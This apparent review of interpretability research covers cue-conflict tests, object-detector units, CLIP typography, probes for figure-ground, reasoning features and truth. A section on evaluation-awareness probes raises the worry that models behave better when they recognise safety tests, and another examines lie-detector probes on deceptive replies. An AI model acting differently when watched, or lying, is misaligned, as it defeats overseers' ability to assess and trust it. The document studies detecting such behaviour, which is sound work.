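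The score leaves out answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let convolutional networks choose from all their labels. On average, the networks chose the shape class for 4% of the conflict images and the texture class for 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. When the networks could choose only from the test's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the matching answers is therefore about 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same images. Because the score is a ratio, it is also the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

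The images also have problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred "texture" includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the cues, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

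### Taking a cue away

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that 20 people and some of the networks kept.

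| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. However, the manipulations differ in strength by the study's own measures. The smoothing filter left about 52% of an image's texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. The shuffle also adds straight edges where the tiles meet. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons between columns. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy, so training has a large effect. The type of image also matters, since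 ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

Kim and colleagues built 6,000 new images that present each cue on its own. Ten classes, such as hourglass, are recognisable by shape, and another ten, such as strawberry, by texture. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's rank among all the network's labels. On the new images, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the old ones. Training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes seemed to increase its preference for shape on the old images, but the separate scores on the new images showed no improvement in its use of either cue.

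The figures 0.49 and 0.77 measure different things. The new test compares how well a network recognises hourglasses by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture, but it never puts the two cues in conflict. A network could use both cues equally well and still classify an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant.

Suppressing a cue and putting cues in conflict can also lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Suppose a "cat" feature fires fully for either a cat's shape or a cat's fur. Removing one cue has no effect, so the feature seems to need neither. If a feature fires only when both cues are present, removing either one stops it from firing. A conflict test that records only which cue wins would show a tie for both features, but their activations differ. The either-cue feature fires for a cat with elephant skin and for an elephant with cat fur,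 while the both-cues feature fires for neither. It is therefore best to record the activation for all four combinations of shape and texture, as in the two-by-two design for depth. The studies by Geirhos, Burgert, Kim and their colleagues measured only the networks' answers.

### Units that looked like object detectors

Researchers have usually based claims about hidden units on the images that activate those units most strongly. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes had units that detected objects such as lamps. Raters looked at each unit's top 60 images, and the paper counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing.

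Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked beyond the top 60 images. They recorded AlexNet's hidden units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, which easily meets the criterion. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. On the two probabilities used to score labels, P(C given A) was 0.98 and P(A given C) was 0.05.

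A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but lets in more of everything else. The hit rate is the share of Monarchs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, in its usual sense, is the share of other images above it. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximised

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

The maximum for this unit was 0.82. Since neither rate can go below 0 or above 1, the unit must have fired for at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other images, which is quite good discrimination. The study also reports that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs, and calls these false alarms. This figure is high largely because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the collection. Even if a unit fired for every Monarch and for just 10% of the other images, 98% of the images it fired for would not be Monarchs.

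Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. The property could be an orange-and-black pattern. Showing the model a scarf with that pattern and a Monarch recoloured blue would test this, whereas counting hits and false alarms on existing photographs does not identify the property.

Units in other networks did no better. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" from each of three networks. None met the 75% criterion, and one had no buses among its top 60 images. Network Dissection's threshold for assigning a label was very low, an IoU above 0.04. Gale and colleagues also showed people artificial images designed to activate AlexNet's units. In the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of viewers agreed on an object for fewer than 5% of units. Even when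 viewers agreed, the object usually differed from the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

The same problem can affect SAE features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that fires for the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they could find in DINOv2 also fired for the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Testing it only on Brazilian pictures would have supported the label "Brazil". The comparison used a handful of chosen images, which is enough to reject that label for the DINOv2 feature but gives only modest support for it for the CLIP feature.

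### When the picture contains a word

CLIP learned from images paired with text from the internet, and it learned to read writing inside images. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP that responds both to pictures of the character and to the written name. If the label means that the character is visible, the neuron's response to a page with only the name on it is a false alarm, but if the label means the concept in any form, both responses are correct.

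Text in a picture can override the rest of the picture when CLIP classifies it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, measured this effect with the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. On a white background, CLIP gave the written colour in 81.1% of cases and the ink colour in 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the ink colour in no more than 2.4% of cases with any of the five question wordings tested.

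They then used the same images to sort CLIP's individual neurons. Some neurons respond to a colour wherever it appears, some to any writing, and some to one colour word in any ink. Multimodal neurons respond to a colour as ink, as background and as a word. Because the word and ink never match in these images, a neuron for the word "red" cannot be mistaken for a neuron for the colour. Colour-word neurons became more common in deeper layers. The sorting relies on the images that activated each neuron most, so it does not measure how often a neuron fails to respond to its colour.

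Conflicting labels also help separate what two probes measure. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph, then fitted one probe for the object and one for the word at every layer of several CLIP models. Because the word was always wrong, the object probe could not succeed by relying on it. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers. Information about the word was scarce at first and rose sharply in the second half of the layers, where the word probe eventually exceeded 99% accuracy. A feature's layer therefore affects whether an object label or a word label is plausible for it.

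Hufe and colleagues also tested whether CLIP uses the information carried by certain attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the image. They stopped these heads, at most about 10% of the total, from contributing to CLIP's summary of the whole image. Accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes rose by up to 22 percentage points when the photographs contained misleading words, and fell by less than one point when they did not.

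*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shows the top images for features in heads that respond to objects and in heads that respond to text. For one feature in an object head, the top images all show mallards. For a feature in a text head, they can have nothing in common except some writing, which heatmaps highlight. Someone looking for a shared object would find none and might dismiss the feature as meaningless.

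### Features that fire beside the object

An object also correlates with its background, so a feature labelled "rabbit" might respond to grass instead. A heatmap showing that the feature fires on the grass would not establish this, because some features in DINOv2 fire on the background without responding to what is there.

Fel and colleagues looked at the dictionary features that matter most for recognising ImageNet classes. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three features included one that fires across much of the picture but not on the animal. The researchers then masked different parts of the image and found that covering the animal made the activation in the surroundings disappear. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts because they seem to mark the patches outside the object in pictures that contain it.

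A transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature's activation at a patch of grass can depend on a rabbit several patches away. A heatmap shows only where the feature is active, so someone labelling it from the highlighted region alone would call it "grass", and new photographs of rabbits on lawns would seem to confirm that label. Masking parts of the image shows which parts the activation depends on.

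The published evidence for Elsewhere concepts consists mainly of example images. Masking also doesn't show which properties of the animal matter. A feature that depends on a rabbit and a feature that depends on any animal would both stop activating when the rabbit is masked. To distinguish them, one could place a rabbit and a fox in turn on the same grass and the same snow, and record the activation in the background.

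### Figure and ground in 25 vision transformers

"Figure" is a more general label than "rabbit". In vision science, the figure is the region of a picture that a viewer sees as an object, and the rest is the ground. Being the figure also correlates with other properties, since photographers tend to put the object near the centre and its surface usually differs from its surroundings.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 models on this distinction. The researchers used photographs with one dominant object and a mask outlining that object. For each layer of each model, they fitted a linear probe that uses a patch's activations to estimate the probability that the patch belongs to the figure. They left out patches that contained both figure and ground, and chose each model's best layer using separate photographs. They then applied the probes to artificial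 images without refitting.

In one set of images, they kept the outlines from the test photographs but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. They also swapped the two fills, and in some versions they split the object with a straight line and filled its halves differently. Four more sets isolated single shape cues:

- Surroundedness: a random shape with background on every side. Half of the shapes were small and away from the centre, and the other half covered 50% to 60% of the picture.
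- Convexity: two regions separated by a curved line, with the one that bulges outward as the figure.
- Parallelism: stripes of constant width that wander across the picture.
- Symmetry: four columns, two with mirror-symmetric edges and two without.

The researchers used several baselines to test simpler explanations. One predicts the figure only from where figures usually are in the photographs. Others use the exact regions and predict the figure from its area or how close it is to the centre. Probes fitted to networks with random weights did much worse on photographs than probes fitted to the trained models, so the figure-ground information comes from training.

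The table gives the accuracy of the 25 trained models and the number that beat all the position and region baselines.

| Test images | Median model | Range | Position only | Best region rule | Models above both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.4% | 95.8–98.2% | 79.8% | 92.4% | 25 |
| Random textures and colours | 95.4% | 85.8–98.6% | 79.8% | 94.4% | 16 |
| Surroundedness | 95.0% | 78.7–98.6% | 72.1% | 66.0% | 25 |
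| Convexity | 63.2% | 55.5–73.0% | 53.1% | 55.0% | 25 |
| Parallelism | 53.5% | 49.8–65.2% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 2 |
| Symmetry | 51.1% | 50.1–56.7% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 8 |

Random textures barely affected the best models. BEiT-3-L, a large model trained on masked images and text, scored 98.1% on photographs and 98.6% on versions refilled with random textures. But a rule based on area alone scores 94.4% on the refilled versions, which is better than nine of the 25 models. Surroundedness is a more demanding test because area and position are poor guides in those images, but most models still scored above 90%. Convexity had a weaker effect, and only two models beat the best region rule on parallelism. For symmetry, even the highest score was close to chance.

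The transfer results are better evidence than the accuracy on photographs. When shape and texture agree, a probe that relies entirely on texture can be as accurate as one that relies on shape, just as a position feature can be mistaken for a distance feature. Random textures carry no information about the figure, so a probe that relies on texture will fail on them. If the researchers had refitted the probe on the new images, its weight would have moved from texture to shape, hiding the failure.

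Probes for the early layers did fail to transfer. They performed better than chance on photographs but close to chance on the artificial images. The study attributes this to properties that occur with figures in photographs but do not reliably indicate them.

A probe trained on photographs may fail on artificial images because they disturb the activations so much that no probe could work. To check for this, the researchers also fitted new probes directly to each artificial set. For BEiT-3-L, accuracy rose from 73% with the original probe to 98% with a new one on convexity, from 64% to 92% on parallelism, and from 50% to 80% on symmetry. The activations therefore carry information about symmetry, but the direction that separates figure from ground in photographs does not follow it. Someone who used only the new probes might have concluded that the model uses symmetry to find objects.

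Larger models generally transferred better, except on convexity and symmetry, where the difference was not significant. Models trained to recognise objects tended to do worse on random textures, mainly when the fill was a plain colour. The experiments do not test whether the models use the figure-ground direction for anything.

For the strongest models, the results rule out texture and central position as the main basis of the "figure" direction. They distinguish less clearly between "figure" and "surrounded region", because the artificial images include no case where the two conflict. A window in a wall would be such a case, since the wall surrounds the sky seen through the window, but the sky is background. In the convexity images, neither region surrounds the other, so those results suggest that the direction follows more than surroundedness, but the effect is much smaller.

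## Language-model features tested by separating wording from meaning

People and models working through a problem often write "wait", "therefore" and "let me check", which are rare in a recipe or a football report. A feature labelled "reasoning" might respond only to these words, just as a "depth" feature might respond only to low position in the frame. One can test this by adding the words to a text without reasoning, such as a recipe, and by rewording an argument to avoid them. A feature that encodes reasoning should not respond to the recipe but should still respond to the argument.

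### Choosing candidate "reasoning" features

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did the same and then tried to prove the resulting labels wrong. They took reasoning text from two collections of worked answers, one to hard maths problems and one to general questions, and non-reasoning text from a large web collection. From each collection they drew 1,000 samples of up to 64 tokens. They recorded every SAE feature's strongest activation in each sample and ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning means in standard deviations. The top 100 features became candidates, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection.

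This selection controls for very little. Worked maths answers differ from web pages in topic and tone as well as in reasoning, so a feature for equations or the first person could rank highly.

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. Its activation must also stay stable when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing the logic. The ranking addresses only the first of these.

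### Adding the words without the reasoning

To test the second criterion, the researchers used token injection. For each candidate feature, they listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning samples, then inserted a few of them into web text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 altered samples with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its largest effect across eight versions.

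The table combines the 14 main configurations, each with its own model, layer and reasoning collection and 100 candidates.

| Class | Effect of the inserted words (d) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

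Injection raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. The range was 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking features.

These percentages include weak effects. If the activations followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 would mean a random altered sample activates the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.8 would raise this to 71%. Between 23% and 66% of candidates reached 0.8 in the main configurations, but no more than 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models. With 500 samples in each group, the weak effects are probably real, but they are a poor reason to relabel a feature.

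A feature that responds to a word may also respond to reasoning. If n in the earlier equation r = a·n + b·l now stands for reasoning and l for the typical words, injection can show that b is above zero but does not estimate a. In the main configuration with the fewest affected candidates, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. Something besides the inserted words may account for the remaining difference in the median. Inserting unrelated words would be a further control, since any insertion disrupts a text and might raise some activations by itself.

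### Keeping the reasoning and changing the words

The researchers then tested features from the context-dependent group, up to 20 per configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some strongly activating samples, and it proposed what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the proposal, and paraphrased the reasoning samples to change their form but keep their content. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search for counterexamples ran for up to ten rounds, or until it had found three of each kind.

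None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as genuine. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to a correlate.

One feature was active on worked calculations and plans that treat the parts of a problem one at a time. It also responded strongly to "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Another was active on a passage that begins by examining the numbers and then works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was almost inactive on a paraphrase in which Jane starts with 7, gives away 4 and keeps the difference, but it responded to a first-person account of stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly". For these features, a label about the style of the text fits better than "reasoning".

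The verdict on all 248 is less secure than these examples. Some readers would count a plan for packing china as simple reasoning. Some paraphrases also seem to lose the reasoning they should keep. One original passage multiplies 63 by 400 in steps, but its apparent paraphrase only remarks that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications easier. A feature that tracked step-by-step calculation would be correct not to activate on that paraphrase. The search also looks for a few failures without estimating how common they are, so a feature could respond correctly to 95% of ordinary texts and still fail. A positive control would help, such as running a feature with a well-established label through the same procedure to see whether it can pass.

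Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. They amplified each of three features by adding its direction to the model's activations at twice the feature's maximum activation. They then measured accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Before steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. One feature left the AIME score unchanged and lowered the GPQA score to 33.3%. The other two lowered AIME to 20.0% and 10.0%, and GPQA to 13.6% and 20.2%. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but a drop from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. The two lowest GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so such strong steering may have disrupted the model's answers. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about what the features encode.

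### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for words. Suppose that the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts of equal total strength. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has size 1 along the same direction. The other is everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, spread over 100 further directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each. Even if an SAE's dictionary contains all 101 directions, the penalty on activations changes an amount x along any of them into

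z = sign(x)·max(|x| − λ/2, 0),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Amounts smaller than λ/2 become zero, and larger ones shrink by λ/2.

With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8, while about 95% of the other entries become zero. The code retains 64% of the cue's squared size and only about 1% of the varying part's. If the varying part were spread over 4 directions instead of 100, the code would retain about half of it. The researchers prove that the retained amount of the varying part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

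The argument assumes that the varying part of reasoning averages to zero, which leaves the cue as the only thing all pieces of reasoning have in common. If a model also had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the formula would preserve that direction along with "wait". The proof explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but whether models represent reasoning that way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theoretical model as motivation for their tests. They also leave open the possibility that groups of features might track reasoning when no single feature does.

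### Recognising a test or its format

A language model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use, so researchers look for a direction in the activations that encodes "this is an evaluation". They usually fit a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from messages people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions have a rigid format, often with lettered options, and chat messages rarely do.

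Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts separately. The test prompts in benchmark format came from existing benchmarks, and the free-form prompts from ordinary use came from real chats. A language model rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions to supply ordinary-use prompts in benchmark format. The free-form test prompts were the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

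| Probe training | Test, benchmark format | Test, free-form | Ordinary use, free-form | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds, with format decorrelated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe has a format effect of about 97 percentage points and a purpose effect of about 2, averaged as in the two-by-two design for depth. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chats used for training. Academic tone does not explain it either, because rewriting the chats in that tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect.

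When format is decorrelated from purpose, the purpose effect is about 96 points and the format effect about 3. This seems to support the label, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The opening line of a MuTual conversation need not contain any sign of a test, so a score of 100% suggests the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset's style.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test probes fitted to a separate set of contrasting prompts. In ten Gemma models, the AUC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. Choosing the best layer for each model inflates these scores, and the averages over layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. Some information about purpose may therefore remain when the format changes, but much less than the usual results suggest.

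The same study reports that another probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 after rewriting, and concludes that the models encode evaluation independently of format. But several of the rewrites only add a fixed passage, such as a request for a certain answer format or a statement that the assistant is being tested. The original difference between multiple-choice questions and user requests remains, so a probe that relies on format could still succeed.

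Nayan and colleagues also examined individual SAE features in a small Gemma model. One had a mean activation of 12.3 on benchmark questions, about 1.6 on ordinary requests in benchmark format, and 0.04 on free-form test prompts. Format alone does not explain these differences, and "evaluation" is a poor label because the feature barely responds to free-form tests. Its most strongly associated tokens include words for "statement" or "assertion" in three languages, so it may respond to questions that present statements to judge.

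Wording matters even when the format stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical tasks in six wordings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairings, the difference between the two mean activations gives a direction. Directions computed from the same pairing on two halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings had an average similarity of 0.37. The directions have something in common, which may be the concept of evaluation, but most of each one is specific to its wording. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of one model family, three pairings gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between model size and apparent awareness.

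*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. The pairs still differ in the words that indicate an evaluation, and Noël's results show how much those words can matter. An unreliable label can also affect later work. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a language model writes seven natural-sounding versions of each test prompt, and the researchers keep the version that an existing probe rates most like ordinary use. If that probe responds to format, this step mainly selects for informal layout.

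### Truth and the word "not"

Probes for truth allow a cleaner separation of wording from meaning. "Paris is in France" is true and its two place names are associated, while "Paris is in Australia" is false and its names are not associated. A probe fitted to such sentences could therefore follow either truth or association. Adding "not" separates the two, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the names are not associated. A feature for association should therefore score false negated sentences above true ones.

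Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that some earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the outcome depends on the layer. They fitted probes to sentences without "not" in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they usually ranked false sentences above true ones, as one would expect from a feature for association. Probes from the middle layers worked on sentences with and without "not". The label "truth" was therefore wrong for the early directions, but this test gave no reason to reject it for those in the middle layers.

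An AUC just above 0.5 would be weaker evidence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes failures on negation more to the language model than to the probe, but it counts any score above 0.5 as success. As with the depth probe, a direction could pass this test and still respond partly to the correlate, which here is association.

The surviving directions had other limits. A probe fitted to statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe fitted to the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction.

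As with depth order, models do not always use information that a probe can read. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could read the truth of plain and negated statements almost perfectly from six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Several of these models still answered questions about negated statements poorly, and assistant training fixed this.

### Truth and obedience

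Truth also has correlates in conversation. Assistants usually tell the truth, so true answers are often the most probable and often follow instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three test sets in which truth conflicts with one of these correlates. In the first, a scoring rule and wrong examples make the false answer more probable. In the second, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. In the third, the model has to put its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round ones. For 7 + 6, the true answer "(13)" breaks the instruction, and "[11]" follows it but is false.

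They also collected 8,916 replies from three language models, half from ordinary assistants and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the original conversations, the system prompt, which assigns the model a role, reveals whether the reply is true. They removed this correlation by placing both the true and the false reply after the same persona's prompt. The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and, in the last row, the team's own probe.

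| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Against probability | Against persona's belief | Against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false simple statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
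| Simple statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five look like good truth probes on the original prompts. The obedience test shows that the four earlier ones respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. They could also respond to truth, for the same reason that token injection cannot rule out a response to reasoning.

For the new probe, the researchers added training examples in which the model was told to give false answers, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience or probability. Its perfect scores on the conflict sets are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the persona replies is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on those personas. Its AUC was also at least 0.900 on the persona replies of the two other models.

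The team discarded questions that the ordinary assistant answered wrongly, so the probe may encode what the assistant would normally say rather than what is true. The researchers also define a lie relative to the assistant's normal answer. The probe may still track other correlates of lying. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt.

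Ungrammatical sentences often sound odd, but so do grammatical sentences in which a verb has an impossible subject or object. A probe labelled as detecting grammaticality could therefore be detecting oddness. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) took probes fitted to plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. The signal was somewhat weaker, but the probes still separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so they were not relying mainly on oddness.

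### What is harder with text

Unlike the distance between a lamp and a camera, the amount of reasoning in a paragraph has no unit of measurement. Apart from cases such as numbers and durations, researchers working with text can usually say only whether a concept is present. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, averaged over its tokens, as a partial substitute for a physical scale. The researchers altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, then fitted new probes to each altered set. The more improbable the text, the less well the probes separated true from false. Because each set had new probes, the decline can't be due to an old probe failing to transfer. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar the wording is, so it can show how a correlate affects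 a truth signal, but it can't provide a graded amount of truth.

Editing text is also less precise than editing a rendered picture, where someone can move a lamp up and keep its distance exactly the same. In text, changing a word can also change the meaning. Adding "therefore" to a recipe presents one step as following from another, and removing it from an argument may hide a link that the reader needed.

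Failures under paraphrase are hard to interpret. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty" direction with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Swapping individual words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If the direction depended only on wording, one might expect heavier rewording to lower the AUC more, so something else about the new questions may have contributed.

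A feature labelled "truth" is easier to test than one labelled "reasoning", because a template such as "X is (not) in Y" can produce every combination of truth, negation and association, and anyone can check the answers on a map. Reasoning has no equally simple template, so someone has to judge whether each paraphrase still contains the reasoning. In the largest test so far, a language model made most of those judgements.

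## Responses to stimuli varied in steps

Comparing near and far objects can show that a feature responds more to near ones, but not how its response changes in between. A tuning curve shows this change by plotting activation against distance in small steps. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article on neurons in an image classifier, calls tuning curves a standard method in neuroscience and recommends them for artificial networks too. Van Dijk and de Croon used pasted cars to test a network's output in a similar way.

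### What the curve adds

Suppose a feature's activation is 2 for a lamp at one metre, 8 at three metres and 3 at nine metres. Someone who compares only three metres with nine will label the feature "near", and someone who compares only one metre with three will label it "far". Across all three distances, activation peaks at three metres, so "about three metres away" is a better label. The position of the peak is the feature's preferred value, and the width of the peak indicates how specific the label should be. If activation only rises or only falls with distance (a monotonic curve), a label such as "near" or "far" may be right.

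Peaked features are easy to miss when searching by linear correlation. If a feature's responses to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, their linear correlation with those values is exactly zero, even though the value completely determines the response. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes this problem in a search for neurons that encode numbers in language models. Ranking neurons by linear correlation returned only monotonic ones, but a search for peaks then found hundreds to thousands of neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model.

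A neat peak can still come from a correlate. Suppose a feature responds most to objects 100 pixels high, whatever their distance. By the earlier formula for apparent height, h = fH/Z, its tuning curve for distance peaks at

Z = fH/100.

With one lamp, the feature appears to prefer a particular distance. With a lamp twice as tall, its response peaks at twice the distance, whereas a true distance feature would peak at the same distance as before. The response curve is therefore worth measuring again after changing a property that should not matter. If the peak moves, the label is wrong or incomplete. If the curve gets taller but still peaks at the same distance, the problem is milder. The feature still prefers three metres, but a dim lamp at three metres and a bright one at four could produce the same activation.

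The peaks of tuning curves also shift in brain recordings. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) discusses a 2013 fMRI experiment in which researchers fitted tuning curves for the number of items people saw. The number that produced the strongest response depended on the size of the items, so the signal may reflect a mixture of number and size.

### Selectivity and width

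Nobody can inspect the curves of thousands of features one by one, so researchers reduce each curve to a few numbers. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, did this for orientation, the angle of a stripe or edge. Orientation repeats every 180 degrees, because a stripe turned halfway round looks the same. Their orientation selectivity index (OSI) treats each response as an arrow. The arrow's length is the response minus the smallest response on the curve, and its direction is twice the orientation, so that 0 and 180 degrees coincide. The index is the length of the combined arrow divided by the total length of all the arrows:

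OSI = |Σ r(θ)·exp(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ).

For example, suppose a feature's responses at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 9, 4, 1 and 4. Subtracting the smallest leaves 8, 3, 0 and 3. After the angles are doubled, the two arrows of length 3 point in opposite directions and cancel, so the combined arrow has length 8. Dividing by the sum of the lengths, 14, gives an index of about 0.57. A feature that responds at only one orientation scores 1, but one with equal peaks at 0 and 90 degrees scores 0, even though its response also depends on orientation.

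To measure the width, Mohan and colleagues fit a bell-shaped curve for angles,

r(θ) = b + A·exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ_pref) − 1]),

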